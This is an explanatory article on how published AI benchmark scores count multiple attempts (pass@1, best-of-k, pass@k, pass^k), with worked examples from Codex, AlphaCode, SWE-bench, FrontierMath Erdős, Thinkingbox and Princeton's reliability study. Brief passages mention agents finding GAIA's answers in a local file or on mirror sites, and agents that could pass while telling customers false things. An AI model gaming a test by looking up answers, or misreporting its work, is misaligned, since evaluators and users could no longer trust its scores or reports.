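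More training data for the verifier raises the peak gain in gold score, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the number of human-style comparisons used for training from 600 to 300,000 and ranked up to 8,192 outputs. The peak gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but on either curve each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the amount of data. The experiment used the gold score to choose the best number of outputs, so its peaks are higher than a user without access to that score could count on.

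### Errors that the agent and the verifier share

The value of f depends on both the verifier and the agent whose work it checks, although the calculations so far treat it as a fixed property of the verifier. If the agent misreads the hotel's change policy, a second copy of the same model may well misread it in the same way and approve the result.

Tests that a model writes for its own code have this weakness. Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, compared them to the public tests supplied with programming problems. The public tests agreed with the official verdict on 93% of candidate programs, while the model's own tests agreed on only 53%. Shared blind spots explain only part of this gap, because a model can also write a test with the wrong expected answer, which rejects correct programs.

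A stronger agent can raise f. Iyengar found that HumanEval's standard tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those written by the much stronger GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues reported more false positives from weaker models, but they counted wrong programs as a share of all accepted programs. That share can be lower for a strong model even when its f is higher, because it writes far fewer wrong programs.

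Suppose the tests accept every correct program, and the weak model succeeds 10% of the time and the strong one 90%. With Iyengar's false acceptance rates, accepted programs are 88% correct for the weak model and 97% correct for the strong one. A hotel that switches to a better agent should still measure f again, because the old figure will probably be too low.

False acceptances also tend to cluster on particular tasks. On the programming benchmark CodeContests, Iyengar found that the public tests accepted no wrong programs for most tasks, but many for a few. Clustering can raise average accuracy. Suppose the hotel's check accepts every wrong attempt on a tenth of its requests and none on the others, so that f still averages 10%. If the agent succeeds 30% of the time on every request and retries until something passes, 93% of results are correct, compared with 79% when the errors are spread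 evenly. But accuracy is only 28% on the requests where the check accepts every wrong attempt, and the hotel cannot tell from the check's verdicts which requests those are.

### What raises the ceiling

A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. Suppose the hotel requires two checks to agree, each with an s of 0.9 and an f of 0.1. Together they accept 81% of correct attempts and 1% of wrong ones. At p = 0.3, this raises the accuracy of accepted attempts from 79% with one check to 97%. A third independent check raises it to 99.7%. Each added check also rejects more attempts, so the agent needs an average of 4.6 attempts to get a result past three checks, compared with 2.9 for one.

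The benefit of a second check shrinks quickly when the two checks make overlapping errors. If half of the wrong attempts that pass the first check also pass the second, two checks give 87% instead of 97%. Using an external tool for one of the checks is one way to make their errors differ. *T1* (2025) proposes tool-based checks for small language models. It also proves that filtering out more wrong answers improves best-of-k selection in a toy setting where half of all answers are correct.

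Asking several language models to vote is a popular substitute for independent checks, but it can make selection worse. Adding votes makes the verdict most judges favor more certain, even when that verdict is to accept a wrong answer. Iyengar showed that voting lowers the ceiling on a task exactly when it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones.

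Iyengar tested this with eight language-model judges and found both outcomes. On MATH-500, which contains competition math problems, at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. Going from one vote to nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones, and the final success rate barely changed. On GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, nine votes reduced the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter and raised the success rate by up to 4.8 percentage points.

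A sound proof checker removes the ceiling. It accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows by formal rules, so f is zero and every accepted proof is correct, however weak the agent that wrote it. Rejecting some correct proofs does little harm, as Stroebl and colleagues point out, because the agent can try again. With an s of 0.9 and an f of zero, ten attempts at p = 0.3 give a correct result 95.7% of the time, close to the oracle's 97.2%. In the remaining cases, no proof is accepted.

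The guarantee covers only the statement the checker receives. To use such a checker for booking changes, the hotel would have to write its whole policy and each guest's request as formal conditions, and a mistake in that translation would let wrong results through again.

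## How published scores choose among attempts

The company that supplies the hotel's booking agent could advertise any of three accurate success rates: 30% for a single attempt, 78% for ten attempts with the hotel's pass/fail check, or 97% for ten attempts judged by the answer key.

Published scores fall into the same three kinds:

- An average of single attempts counts every attempt by itself. This is pass@1, however many runs go into the average.
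- A best-of-k score with a usable selector grades one result per task. Something that has no access to the answer key picks that result from k attempts.
- An any-of-k score compares all k attempts with the answer key and counts the task as solved if one is right. This is pass@k.

Readers can tell these scores apart by checking the methodology note for how many results per task are graded against the answer key. "Averaged over 10 trials" means a single-attempt score, although it involves ten runs. "Parallel test-time compute" or "high compute" usually means that the system made many attempts and submitted one. "Solved at least once", or pass@k with k above 1, means that a task counts as solved if any graded attempt is correct. The label "pass@1" is not enough to identify a single-attempt score, because some publishers also use it when a system submits one of many attempts.

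Some publishers report several kinds of score together. Snorkel AI (2026) lists pass^3, pass@1 and pass@3 side by side, with definitions, on the leaderboard for its software-engineering test, Senior SWE-Bench. *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, covers two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 very hard math problems. The model solved six problems (13%) in each run. Epoch reported the eight problems (17%) solved in at least one run as pass@2, so the model solved only four (8%) both times. The two runs also used different software, so chance may not fully explain why the model solved different problems in each.

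### Codex and AlphaCode

Chen and colleagues published all three kinds of score for one model in 2021. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions, solved 37.7% of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval with one sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 77.5% when one correct sample was enough, and 44.5% when only the sample with the highest mean log-probability was submitted.

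The mean log-probability is the average logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote, so anyone who runs the model can calculate it without an answer key. Using it to select an attempt recovered only 6.8 of the 39.8 points between one sample and the oracle, or 17%. The paper's baseline is unclear, because another of its tables gives 32.2% for a single sample from the same model, which would raise the recovered share to 27%.

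Chen and colleagues also found that choosing the program with the highest total log-probability, instead of the highest average per token, could do slightly worse than picking at random. Each extra token lowers the total, so this rule favors short programs.

The paper's abstract leads with plain Codex, which solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample and 70.2% "with 100 samples per problem" (72.3% in the results table). It omits that the 70.2% depends on using the answer key to pick a correct sample from the 100, so someone who reads only the abstract could easily mistake that figure for the success rate a programmer would get.

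The best settings also differ between the two kinds of score. For a smaller Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because more varied samples are more likely to include a correct one. The two scores in a results table can therefore come from different settings, and a user may not be able to get both from one setup.

A better selector recovered far more of the oracle gap. On APPS, a set of programming problems whose descriptions include three worked examples, Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 programs per problem and kept those that gave the right output on the examples. On the introductory problems, a single unfiltered program succeeded 4.1% of the time and a program from the filtered set 22.8%, while at least one of the 1,000 programs was correct for 25.0% of problems. Filtering thus recovered 89% of the gap on these problems and 70% on the harder interview-level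 ones. The paper accurately calls the 22.8% figure "filtered pass@1", but producing it takes 1,000 samples per problem.

In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) used a score that combines a usable selector with an oracle. AlphaCode generated up to a million programs for each contest problem but could submit only ten. They write this score as 10@k, where k is the number of programs generated.

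To narrow a million programs to ten, the software first ran them all on the examples in the problem description, which eliminated more than 99% but could still leave thousands. A second model then generated more inputs, and the software grouped the programs that gave identical outputs on them. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest. This probably works because correct programs behave alike and so form larger groups than incorrect ones, which fail in different ways.

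AlphaCode generated a million programs per problem and used filtering to select ten to submit. A problem counted as solved if any of the ten passed the hidden tests, and AlphaCode solved 34.2% of the problems in its validation set. This rule is much stricter than pass@k, which would let the judge test all million programs. Without the filtering, generating more programs brought no improvement. Someone using AlphaCode outside a contest would still have to choose among the ten programs, with no judge to run them.

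The cap on submissions also affected AlphaCode's results in simulated contests on the website Codeforces. With at most ten submissions per problem, AlphaCode placed in the top 54.3% on average and used 2.4 submissions for each problem it solved. In later runs without the cap, it placed in the top 48.8% but used 28.8 submissions per solved problem.

### One model, four SWE-bench scores

*Claude Sonnet 4.5*, Anthropic's September 2025 launch page for the model, reports a SWE-bench Verified score of 77.2%, averaged over ten trials on all 500 tasks. It also reports separate "high compute" scores that use parallel attempts. *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), from the coding-agent company Verdent, adds two scores of its own for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

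| Score | Published by | How it treats several attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 77.2% | Anthropic | Averages single attempts |
| 82.0% | Anthropic | Picks one of several parallel attempts without the answer key |
| 76.1% | Verdent | Counts a single attempt |
| 81.2% | Verdent | Counts a task as solved if any of three attempts passes |

The two higher scores are less than a point apart but measure different things. According to R&D World, Anthropic reached 82.0% by making multiple attempts at each task, discarding those that broke tests already visible in the software project, and having an internal scoring model pick one of the rest. That score counts a task as solved only if the selected result was correct. Verdent's 81.2% is the share of tasks for which at least one of three submitted results passed the hidden tests.

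Verdent argues that pass@3 is closer to how developers work, since they try something, see it fail, roll back and try again. That is true when the developer notices the failure. But Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* uses the benchmark's hidden tests to decide whether an attempt failed, and a developer fixing a new bug doesn't have such tests.

Anthropic's selector works without an answer key, but a customer without the internal scoring model could not reproduce the 82.0% exactly. Calculating the recovered share would also require the number of attempts and the any-of-k score for those same attempts. Press coverage can omit such details; Neowin's *Anthropic launches Claude Sonnet 4.5, claims it's the world's best coding model* reported the score only as 82%.

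Anthropic had already published both kinds of score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. According to *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, a forum post on the release, the company generated 256 responses to each question on two science and math tests and used a learned scoring model to pick the best. Papernotes' *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet*, a secondary source, gives SWE-bench Verified scores of 63.7% without parallel attempts and 70.3% with them, on a subset of 489 tasks. If the other 11 tasks had counted as failures, the 70.3% would have been about 68.8%. Leaving out tasks can also affect a score, though here it matters less than selecting among attempts.

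### When the rules allow several answers

The first two versions of ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks, use colored grids. The test taker works out a rule from a few pairs of input and output grids, then applies it to a new input to produce an output grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the annual competition, states that the test taker has two attempts per test input. Under the scoring rule in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, a solver submits exactly two outputs and gets credit if either matches the answer, so the score is any-of-two.

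The organisers say they allow two answers because some puzzles are ambiguous, according to a statement quoted in *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. If two rules fit the examples, a solver who has found both can only guess which one the designer meant, so scoring only one answer would partly measure luck. On an unambiguous puzzle, the second answer gives the solver another chance to be right without resolving any ambiguity.

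Human testers also had two attempts per task, so the rule doesn't favor machines over people. ARC Prize (2025) reports that at least two people solved each ARC-AGI-2 task within that limit. But an ARC-AGI-2 score can't be compared directly with a score based on one answer per task. The term "single run" in ARC Prize's testing policy, which rules out averaging, could be confusing. It means one pass through the whole set of puzzles, with two answers allowed for each.

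Programming contests give the solver more help, because the judge responds between submissions. At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, one more than the best human team. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison (2025), a blog note, GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. Its first submission was correct on 11 problems, and its ninth was correct on the hardest one. VentureBeat's *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition show enterprise AI* quotes OpenAI as saying that the same judging process applied to its submissions and the human teams'.

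The system scored 11 out of 12 on first submissions alone. Those 11 are best-of-k results with a usable selector, since the models could compile and test their code before submitting but had no answer key. The twelfth is an any-of-nine result, since the system received eight rejections, each confirming that its program was wrong and that it should try again. A company using the same system to write software would have received the first wrong program with no sign of the error.

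Human teams get the same verdicts, so this is a fair contest result. The submission count excludes any programs the models wrote and discarded beforehand. A commenter under jonathanirvings's Codeforces post says Google's Gemini solved ten problems at the same contest with 17 submissions, but that comment is a weak source.

### FrontierMath Erdős

In August 2026, a website run by Thomas Bloom listed 652 of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems as unsolved. On September 1, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 of these problems, which Bloom chose because he considered them both important and difficult. AI systems must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof.

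Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave each of five models one attempt at each of 68 problems, with limits of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, a score of 3%. The other four solved none. Astra disproved problem 74, on the coloring of infinite graphs, for $218 and proved problem 126, on the prime factors of sums, for $247.

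Epoch also made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and varying agent setups. Over all attempts, including the benchmark run, the model solved five problems at least once:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
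| 56 other problems | 0 of 172 | none |

Astra had failed on the remaining seven problems in the benchmark run, and Epoch lists no completed repeat attempts at them. Five out of 68 is 7%, but Adamczewski and Bloom say this is not a benchmark score. It isn't a pass@k score either, because the number of attempts, the budget and the setup all varied.

The five solutions cost more than $220,000 in computing, or over $44,000 each. Adamczewski and Bloom put the benchmark run at roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. That figure matches 68 attempts at $300 each, but Astra's run cost more. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so Epoch's software calculated its cost at an older model's prices, and Astra turned out to be about twice as expensive. Attempts that reached the nominal $300 limit had spent $545 to $572, which puts the whole run at about $37,000.

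This mistake also affected the score. Astra disproved problem 1 during the benchmark run, but the true cost was $405, which was over the budget. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore excluded that solution, lowering the score from three problems to two. They acknowledge that this correction is imperfect, because the model was given the wrong remaining budget during the run and might have spent it differently with the right figure.

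### Why one proof is enough, and which failures still matter

Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, concerns how tightly whole numbers can be packed if every subset of them must have a different sum. Astra failed to solve it in two of four attempts, but its successful disproofs are still valid. A sound proof checker accepts no wrong proofs, so one accepted proof settles the question no matter how many other attempts fail.

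The formal statement can still be wrong, so Bloom reviewed the 18 conjectures, out of 68, that software had translated into Lean. The checker can also understate an agent's ability, because a correct argument counts as a failure if the agent can't express it in Lean. For an earlier Erdős problem that an OpenAI model resolved, the written proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines of code.

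A claim about an agent's ability, unlike a claim about a theorem it proved, depends on how often the agent failed. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about AI results in mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Ten announced solutions could come from a system that tried 12 problems or from one that tried 1,000, and the first would be far more useful on the next problem.

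Costs can mislead in the same way. If Epoch had reported only the cheapest successful attempt at each of the five problems, the total would have been $1,586, less than 1% of what it spent. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes the company as saying that the tokens needed to find them cost roughly $2,000. It is unclear from the quote whether the $2,000 includes failed attempts or attempts at other problems.

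I think publishers should disclose every completed attempt, on both solved and unsolved problems. For problem 571, the two failures show that someone repeating the experiment should expect to need about three attempts, not one. For an unsolved problem, readers need the number of attempts to judge how much the failures prove. An agent with a true success rate of one in three would still fail three times in a row about 30% of the time, and three straight failures rule out only success rates above about 63% with 95% confidence.

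Later results confirmed that many of the unsolved problems could be solved. By October 29, 2026, humans or AI had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page. Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. The page separately lists solutions from benchmark runs, Epoch's other attempts and outsiders, so the later solutions don't raise any model's score.

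### What a score report should state

A score report should first give k, the number of attempts per task, and how many results per task were checked against the answer key. AlphaCode's 10@k notation includes both numbers. If k varied between tasks, as it did in Epoch's extra attempts, the report should list k for each task.

The next item is what selected among the attempts, what information that selector had, and whether a user can run it. This item also covers any contest judge that returns results between submissions and any feedback from hidden tests.

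The budget should cover all k attempts and the selection step, in money or tokens, and include any time limit. A cost per success should include the failed attempts.

Finally, evaluators should report whether they discarded any runs or tasks, and why. Adamczewski and Bloom disclose that they left out extra attempts cut short by infrastructure failures. Leaving out such runs is reasonable if the crashes are unrelated to the task. But if long, difficult attempts crash more often, dropping them raises the success rate. If two of the hotel agent's seven failures were crashes and the supplier dropped them, the agent's success rate would rise from 30% (three of ten) to 37.5% (three of eight).

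## Benchmarks that run the same task many times

To learn how often its booking agent succeeds, the hotel would have to give it the same request many times under the same conditions. Repeated-run benchmarks do this. They keep the model, harness, tools and settings fixed, start every attempt from a fresh copy of the task, and grade each result with a program. The same runs give pass@1, pass@k and pass^k, and nobody chooses which attempts to publish.

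τ-bench set the pattern in 2024. Yao and colleagues had a language model play the customers of an airline and an online shop, and compared the database after each conversation with the state it should have reached. Even agents built on GPT-4o, then among the strongest models, solved fewer than half of the tasks on a single attempt. In the shop tasks, their pass^8 was below 25%.

A grader that used only the conversation would miss most failures. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent changed something in the database and ended the conversation normally. In 67%, the last tool response also contained no explicit error. The database comparison found at least one unintended change in 43% of the failures and a missing change in 25%.

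### Thinkingbox: 20 attempts at each of 507 tasks

Thinkingbox-Bench, from Microsoft and four universities, applies this design to 507 tasks: 98 in retail, 104 in travel, 100 in car insurance, 104 in a bank's internal IT support and 101 in a consulting firm's IT and HR support. Li and colleagues based the tasks on confidential support cases, which they rebuilt with invented companies and records. Each of the 18 models they tested made 20 attempts at each task, for a total of 182,520 attempts.

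The grading program checks only whether the final database matches a single correct state, not how the agent reached it. For 30 tasks, a language model also judges whether the closing message meets a requirement, such as not revealing confidential hotel information. On the other 477 tasks, an agent that makes the right change passes even if it tells the customer something false about it.

These are the results for the six models with the highest pass@1:

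| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 as reported | Passed 20 of 20 | Passed 1 to 19 times | Never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 241 (47.5%) | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% | 128 (25.2%) | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 22.0% | 82 (16.2%) | 358 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 88.6% | 25.4% | 102 (20.1%) | 347 | 58 |
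| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 231 (45.6%) | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 68 (13.4%) | 408 | 31 |

Astra and Kimi-K3 are less than a point apart on pass@1, but Astra passed 231 tasks every time, compared with 68 for Kimi-K3. Kimi-K3 passed 476 tasks at least once, compared with 360 for Astra. Astra ranks fifth on pass@1, second on pass^20 and last by a wide margin on pass@20. It is therefore closer to agent A from the section on probability theory, and suits a company that wants to hand over whole categories of requests. Kimi-K3 is closer to agent B, and suits a company that can check results easily and undo failed attempts.

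Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 also have similar pass@1 scores, with 95% confidence intervals that overlap almost completely (62.8% to 70.2% and 62.2% to 68.5%). But Claude Opus 5 succeeded on all 20 attempts for nearly twice as many tasks as GPT-5.4.

Kimi-K3 passed at least 116 of the 147 tasks that Astra never passed, so most of those tasks are not broken. Failing all 20 attempts at a task suggests that the model makes the same mistake each time, perhaps by misreading a rule. An error that recurs in every run gives developers something specific to fix. In one failed attempt from the benchmark, an employee asked for more rights in an application he could already use. Under the policy, the agent should have treated this as a new access request, but it tried to grant the rights directly. The system refused because the employee already had access, and the agent didn't recover.

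The ranking also changes with the type of task. Claude Opus 5 leads overall, but on the travel tasks its pass@1 is 50.0%, compared with 68.1% for GPT-5.4.

### Counting 20 successes out of 20

For most models in the table, the reported pass^20 is higher than the share of tasks passed in all 20 runs. Li and colleagues used the short formula for pass^k, which raises each task's success rate to the kth power, so a task with 19 successes adds 0.95^20, or 0.36 of a task, and one with 18 adds 0.12. With 20 runs, the unbiased estimator counts only tasks with 20 successes. For Kimi-K3, the short formula gives 17.6% and the unbiased estimator 13.4%.

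Li and colleagues prefer the short formula because the unbiased one gives zero for every task with fewer than k successes, which makes weak models hard to tell apart. That is a fair reason for a single hard task. But over 507 tasks, the unbiased formula's errors tend to cancel, while the short formula's upward bias remains.

The reported column may also mix the two methods. Claude Opus 5's 47.53% is exactly 241 out of 507. It passed another 160 tasks between 1 and 19 times, with an average of 12 successes, and the short formula would have added to the score for any of these with 16 or more. Some of them very likely had that many. Ranking by the counts avoids this problem and puts Claude Opus 5 first and Astra second, although the gap of ten tasks is too small to establish an order.

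With 95% confidence, 20 successes in 20 attempts rule out only success rates below about 86%, so attempts at some of the 241 tasks may still fail one time in ten.

### Failures that are not the agent's

Pass^20 is very sensitive to faults in the test. If 1% of attempts fail for reasons unrelated to the agent, an agent that never makes a mistake passes all 20 attempts on only 82% of tasks. Pass@20 barely changes, because the agent has 19 other chances to pass.

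Thinkingbox counts API and other system errors as failed attempts, after retrying some temporary ones. An attempt can also fail because the simulated customer invents a fact, such as an order number, and sends the agent to the wrong record.

Li and colleagues had two language models look for unsupported or contradictory statements in 19,390 customer replies. The models flagged 6.3% of the replies, but two human reviewers checked a sample of the flags and confirmed only about half. In 1,000 conversations per agent, the models flagged about nine replies to Claude Opus 5 and 303 to GPT-5.2, partly because GPT-5.2 drew more than twice as many replies from the customer. Some of the flagged replies may have caused failures, so GPT-5.2's pass^20 of 11.8% may be somewhat too low, but the audit doesn't establish how many did.

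However, an agent may do worse with real customers than on this benchmark, because the simulated customer is patient, never changes its goal and never deliberately gives wrong information.

### Princeton's four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a broader definition. They took four dimensions from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering, and divided them into twelve measures:

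- Consistency covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions in a similar order, and cost about the same.
- Robustness is how much of its accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
- Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety covers how often the agent breaks a rule, such as charging the wrong amount, and how serious the violations are.

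Rabanser and colleagues average the first three scores to get the overall reliability score, and report safety separately because an average could hide a rare but disastrous action.

The study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA, which has 165 tasks involving web browsing and files, and on 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. It left out the other 24 because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it. In further runs, the test software rewrote the instructions, renamed data fields or made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

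Accuracy, which Rabanser and colleagues use to mean the average success rate, rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little. Most models performed well when tools failed, but some did noticeably worse when the same instruction was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, so their runs vary more.

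Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's website, also reports this pattern for the newest models in the study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which were more accurate than earlier models from the same companies but no more reliable on GAIA. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists its consistency as 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench, on a scale where 1 is perfectly consistent.

Two further pages, Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, allow a closer comparison, though the two models may have run with different reasoning settings:

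| τ-bench, 26 airline tasks | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Predictability | 0.695 | 0.844 |
| Robustness | 0.922 | 0.973 |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Accuracy rose by 19 points, while outcome consistency barely changed. Most of the gain in overall reliability came from predictability, because GPT-5.5 was better at judging whether it had succeeded.

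### The corrected consistency formula

Outcome consistency for one task is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of the task's five runs that succeeded. The benchmark score is the average over tasks. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two.

An earlier version of the study used a different formula, which four readers independently found to be wrong. It divided the variance of a task's outcomes by the largest variance possible at that task's success rate, then subtracted the ratio from 1. Whenever a task's five runs had mixed outcomes, the ratio was 1.25 and the result was −0.25, which the software replaced with zero. A task with four successes and one failure therefore got the same score as one with three successes and two failures, and the old benchmark score was the share of tasks on which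 all five runs had the same outcome.

Princeton attributes the mistake to how the formula estimated variance from a small sample. But the divisor was also a problem. Even if the formula had used the plain observed variance, the ratio would have been exactly 1, and every mixed task would still have scored zero. The new formula divides by 0.25, the largest variance a pass/fail result can have.

The correction can only raise scores, since it gives partial credit to mixed tasks and leaves the others at 1. The final version of the study also added new models and stopped agents from finding GAIA's answers in a local file or on websites that host copies of them. Comparing old and new scores therefore doesn't isolate the formula's effect.

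The new score describes the five observed runs and is a biased estimate of the score that more runs would give. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time on every task should score zero, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average.

### What a consistency score leaves out

An agent that fails a task on every attempt gets a perfect consistency score. While auditing their software, the Princeton researchers found that a missing component had made the agent fail every GAIA task with an Excel file, and those tasks would have counted as perfectly consistent.

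In Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, one agent with 20.0% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.72, while another with 74.7% accuracy has 0.64. For a user who needs correct results, the second agent is far more dependable. Accuracy m and outcome consistency C can be combined to show this. If both come from the same five runs per task, the unbiased estimate of the probability that two attempts both succeed is:

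pass^2 = m − 5(1 − C)/16

This gives about 11% for the first agent and 63% for the second.

By the same formula, GPT-5.2's pass^2 on τ-bench is about 54% and GPT-5.5's is about 74%, a gain as large as the gain in accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately separate reliability from accuracy, and by their definition GPT-5.5 improved little in consistency. But an airline passenger wants a correct result each time, and GPT-5.5 is much better at providing that.

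With only 26 tasks, small differences in consistency mean little. If a single task went from five successes to three, the score would fall by 0.037, more than the difference between the two models.

### A stronger model that was much more consistent

In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a large gain in consistency. They tested agents on root-cause analysis, the task of finding the component that started a failure in an online service made of many small programs. Each of the 90 cases includes measurements from before and during the failure and a list of candidate components, and most also include logs. An attempt succeeds if the agent's first answer names a component that caused the failure.

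GPT-6 Luna and the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol made three passes over the cases. Both ran in OpenAI's coding agent Codex and in a harness that let them query the data with SQL, a database language. Average accuracy rose from about 69% with Luna to 84% with Sol in the SQL harness and 87% in Codex.

Most of the gain came from cases that Luna had already solved sometimes. The share of cases solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 points, while the share solved in some passes but not all fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. The share solved in all three passes must therefore have risen from about half to about four fifths.

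Sol achieved this with less searching than Luna. It made fewer calls and examined fewer components, and it looked at the faulty component in only a few more cases per hundred. Bi and colleagues conclude that Sol made better use of what it saw. Longer reasoning led Luna to search more but raised its accuracy by only a few points. The researchers ran the longer-reasoning setups only once, so it is unknown whether extra reasoning makes Luna more consistent.

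Luna's results also show that a harness can add capability without adding consistency. When Luna answered in a single call from a prepared package of evidence, 26% of cases failed in every pass. With the SQL harness or Codex, only 14% to 16% did, but about the same share of cases had mixed results across passes.

### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of measure doesn't explain the disagreement, because the root-cause agents' outcome consistency would also rise by Princeton's formula, from about 0.7 with Luna to 0.93 with Sol. Sol's high accuracy doesn't explain it either. If Sol had an 87% chance of success on every case, about a third of cases would still have mixed results after three passes.

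The tasks are a more likely reason. In root-cause analysis, all the evidence is in fixed files, the agent changes nothing, and it can drop a wrong idea before it answers. An agent on τ-bench talks to a simulated customer who words things differently each time, and it can make a wrong change to a booking halfway through. GAIA agents search the live web. A stronger model can't remove this outside variation, although it may respond to it more consistently.

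The studies also compare different models. Luna is a cheap model and Sol a much stronger one from almost the same generation, whereas the Princeton study follows successive models over two years and ends before GPT-6. The newest models may be more consistent than earlier ones.

Thinkingbox gives some support to this idea. Of the benchmark's 507 tasks, GPT-5.4 had mixed results on 334 and the newer Astra on 129. Claude Opus 5 had mixed results on 160, less than half as many as Claude Sonnet 4.6. These agents also deal with customers and change records, so a changing environment doesn't prevent consistency. But newer models aren't always steadier, since GPT-5.6 Sol had mixed results on more tasks than GPT-5.4. Astra was also steadier partly because it failed more tasks on every attempt, 102 more than GPT-5.4 did. The stronger root-cause model, in contrast, solved slightly more cases at least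 once than the weaker one.

Bi and colleagues compared only one pair of models this way, both from OpenAI. Their result shows that a better model can be much more consistent, but not that it usually will be.

### How far a single run moves by chance

Suppose an evaluator runs each of T tasks once. On a fixed set of tasks with independent attempts, the standard deviation of the score from run to run is:

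√(average of p(1 − p) / T)

If an agent has a 60% chance of solving each task, its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points on a benchmark of 500 tasks, 5.2 points on 90 tasks and 9.6 points on 26. If the agent instead always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest, its score doesn't vary, because only tasks with mixed results add noise.

This fits the results of Bjarnason and colleagues, who ran software-repair agents ten times each on 500 tasks and found that each agent's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The highest and lowest of ten runs typically differ by about three standard deviations, so these agents had standard deviations of roughly 1 to 2 points. A 2-point difference between two agents after one run each could easily be luck.

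The root-cause study had fewer cases, and its scores varied much more with Luna. Luna in Codex solved 62%, 69% and 76% of cases in its three passes, while Sol in Codex stayed between 86.7% and 87.8%. The share of mixed cases implies a standard deviation of about 3.5 points for Luna, so a 14-point spread is wider than chance would usually produce. Something else may have changed between passes. A developer who compared two harnesses on Luna with one pass each could easily have picked the worse one.

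Averaging several runs shrinks this noise quickly. With Thinkingbox's 20 runs on 507 tasks, it adds at most half a point to the standard error of pass@1. Claude Opus 5's interval still extends nearly 4 points on each side because Li and colleagues also account for uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which more runs of the same tasks can't reduce. The main benefit of going from five runs to 20 is therefore seeing more clearly which tasks the agent always solves and which it solves only sometimes.

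### Whether training turns pass@k into pass@1

If an agent sometimes solves a task, training might make it solve the task nearly every time. The user would then get from one attempt what previously took many attempts and a verifier to choose among them.

Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to train two models in their sandbox on tasks separate from the benchmark. On the 507 benchmark tasks, pass@1 rose from 51.7% to 60.8% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 5.7% to 13.3% for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Before training, their pass@20 was 89.4% and 29.2%, so the gains in pass@1 equal 24% of the oracle gap at 20 attempts for the larger model and 33% for the smaller one.

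They published only pass@1 for the trained models, but Milletarì and Kundu's comparison, described earlier, suggests that most of the larger model's gain came from tasks it could already solve.

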